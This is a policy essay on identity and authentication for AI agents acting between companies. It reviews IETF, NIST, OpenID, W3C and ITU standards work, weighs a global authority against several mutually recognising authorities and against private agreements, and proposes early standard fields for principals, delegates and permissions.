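I found no law that sets a deadline for authentication between companies' agents. The best argument against passing one now is that engineers haven't agreed on how agents should authenticate. According to notes from a June meeting of the OAuth group (IETF, 2026), there were 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, a number described in the notes as "overwhelming". Seven of the drafts were on the mechanics of delegation. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated proposals with the same name, AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID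 Foundation, which maintains login standards. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth.

A law could avoid choosing between them by requiring a result. For example, it could require a company that accepts payment instructions from an agent to be able to identify the business responsible for that agent. Regulators could name acceptable standards later. Applying the law first to payments or medical records would also spare operators of weather agents from unnecessary rules.

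### What official and standards bodies have finished

NIST has one finished publication that helps, its September guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). They recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Agents use such tokens, but so does most other online software.

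NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Booth and colleagues plan to build example systems from commercial products and publish a voluntary practice guide. On 27 October, NIST published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

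NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. According to ANSI (2026), the private body that coordinates American standards, the initiative's aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, research on agent security and identity, and US leadership in international standards bodies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page adds the goal of "cementing U.S. dominance", which may make other governments reluctant to rely on an American trust anchor.

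Engineers at the IETF agree more on the need for a standard than on its contents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a July session in Vienna on starting a new working group. In non-binding shows of hands, participants favored forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. There were 137 people who offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. One participant asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, which already work at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Another, Stephen Farrell, objected that nobody had shown that agents could safely pass on such complicated authorization information.

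The November meeting in San Francisco did not produce a finished standard for agent identity either. But by December the WIMSE group had adopted a draft called AIMS, which Flanagan describes as an identity management system for AI. AIMS is still a draft, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the July proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, has less official standing than AIMS.

| Body | Most relevant work | Status in late 2026 |
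|---|---|---|
| NIST | Protecting tokens | Final guidelines, September 2026 |
| NIST | Agent identity | Consultation complete, practice guide planned |
| IETF | WIMSE, including AIMS | Working group drafts |
| IETF | Agent communication protocols | Session on forming a group, July 2026 |
| OpenID Foundation | Agent authorization | Proposals under development |
| W3C | AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Discussion |
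| Agentic AI Foundation | A2A and MCP | Published specifications |
| ITU | Security and identity for agents | Workshops and study group discussions |

In March, the OpenID Foundation sent the US government recommendations on securing agents (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). A W3C community group was already meeting in autumn 2025 (W3C, 2025), but such groups can't issue formal web standards. The ITU's recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. In Vienna, the ITU's Taddei asked the IETF to use the ITU's work instead of redefining identity, and another participant said the Agentic AI Foundation was preparing common definitions.

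So many standards bodies are involved that they could easily produce incompatible rules. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) compared only the W3C and the IETF and found less direct duplication than one might expect, because groups with similar names often work on different problems. The two AAuth proposals suggest that duplication is worse in authorization.

### One authority, several, or private agreements

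A single worldwide authority would be simplest for a company that receives requests from strangers, because the company would need to trust only one key. But the authority's mistakes would affect everyone, and whichever government controlled it could cut off another country's companies. Something similar happened in 2022, when sanctions made it hard for some Russian organizations to renew their web certificates. Russia then set up its own certificate authority, but the major international browsers don't trust it.

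Private agreements don't give power to any central body. The repair shop and its supplier can exchange keys directly, as AS2 users do. But 1,000 companies that all wanted to deal with each other would need 499,500 agreements, and companies new to each other would have no agreement to rely on.

Several authorities could instead recognize each other's credentials. If each of ten national authorities vouched for its own country's companies, they would need only 45 agreements among themselves, or one set of common rules. The EU does this for electronic signatures. Each member state supervises its own providers and must accept the highest grade of signature from providers in the other states.

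| Arrangement | Works between strangers? | Who can exclude a company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global authority | Yes | The authority, everywhere | One failure or political decision affects everyone |
| Several that recognize each other | Yes, where recognition exists | Its own authority | A careless authority can mislead companies in other countries |
| Private agreements | No | Each partner, for itself | Too many agreements to maintain |

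Mutual recognition can spread the damage from a break-in at one authority. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used one to spy on people in Iran. At the time, browsers let almost any recognized authority vouch for any website. An agent system should let each authority vouch only for companies in its own country or industry, so that an intruder at a Dutch registry couldn't issue false credentials for a Brazilian bank.

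Recognition can also end. When Britain left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, the certificates that British payment firms used to identify themselves to banks were due to be revoked, and the UK regulator had to make banks accept another kind. Regulators had months to prepare, but a diplomatic dispute might leave much less time. Companies would therefore be wise to keep private agreements with their most important partners as a backup.

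Several authorities, each with limited scope, look like the best basis for dealings between companies with no existing relationship. Companies that already have contracts with each other could keep using their existing credentials.

### What has to come early

Once agents are in wide use, message formats are harder to change than registries or liability rules, because every company that handles a request has to understand the new version. If Maria's travel agent adds a field naming her as the principal, the broker's older software could drop it before the request reaches the hotel. Caller ID signatures disappear at old switches for much the same reason.

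The protocols therefore need standard fields for the principal and each delegate now, while few companies depend on the protocols. The fields could be optional for trivial requests, and the principal's field could hold a code that only the payment service can trace to Maria. SpruceID, an identity company, recommended to NIST that every agent's identifier be traceable to the organization that owns it and to a legally responsible person. At the Vienna session, Naveed Ihsanullah added that someone may need to know who was responsible for an agent after its credentials expire. The record of an agent's owner therefore has to be kept longer than the agent's keys.

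Each permission also needs its own identifier. Pamela Dingle pointed out in Vienna that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. Companies can build better revocation services later, but a service can't cancel one of Maria's permissions unless it can tell that permission from the others.

Recipients also need a rule for fields they don't understand. Software that checks web certificates, for example, must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize a field marked critical. Without such a rule, the hotel's older software might ignore a new restriction, such as "refundable rooms only", and charge Maria for a nonrefundable room.

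There is still time to make these changes. A2A already passes an identifier that groups related messages, though the identifier doesn't prove anyone's authority. A participant in Vienna noted that the next version of MCP would remove sessions, so its maintainers are still willing to make deep changes. Such changes will get harder once other companies' orders and payments depend on the current format.

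A worldwide registry, hardware attestation, and ratings of agents' past behavior can be added later, because a bank can require any of them from its own partners even if other businesses, such as garages and hotels, haven't updated their software.
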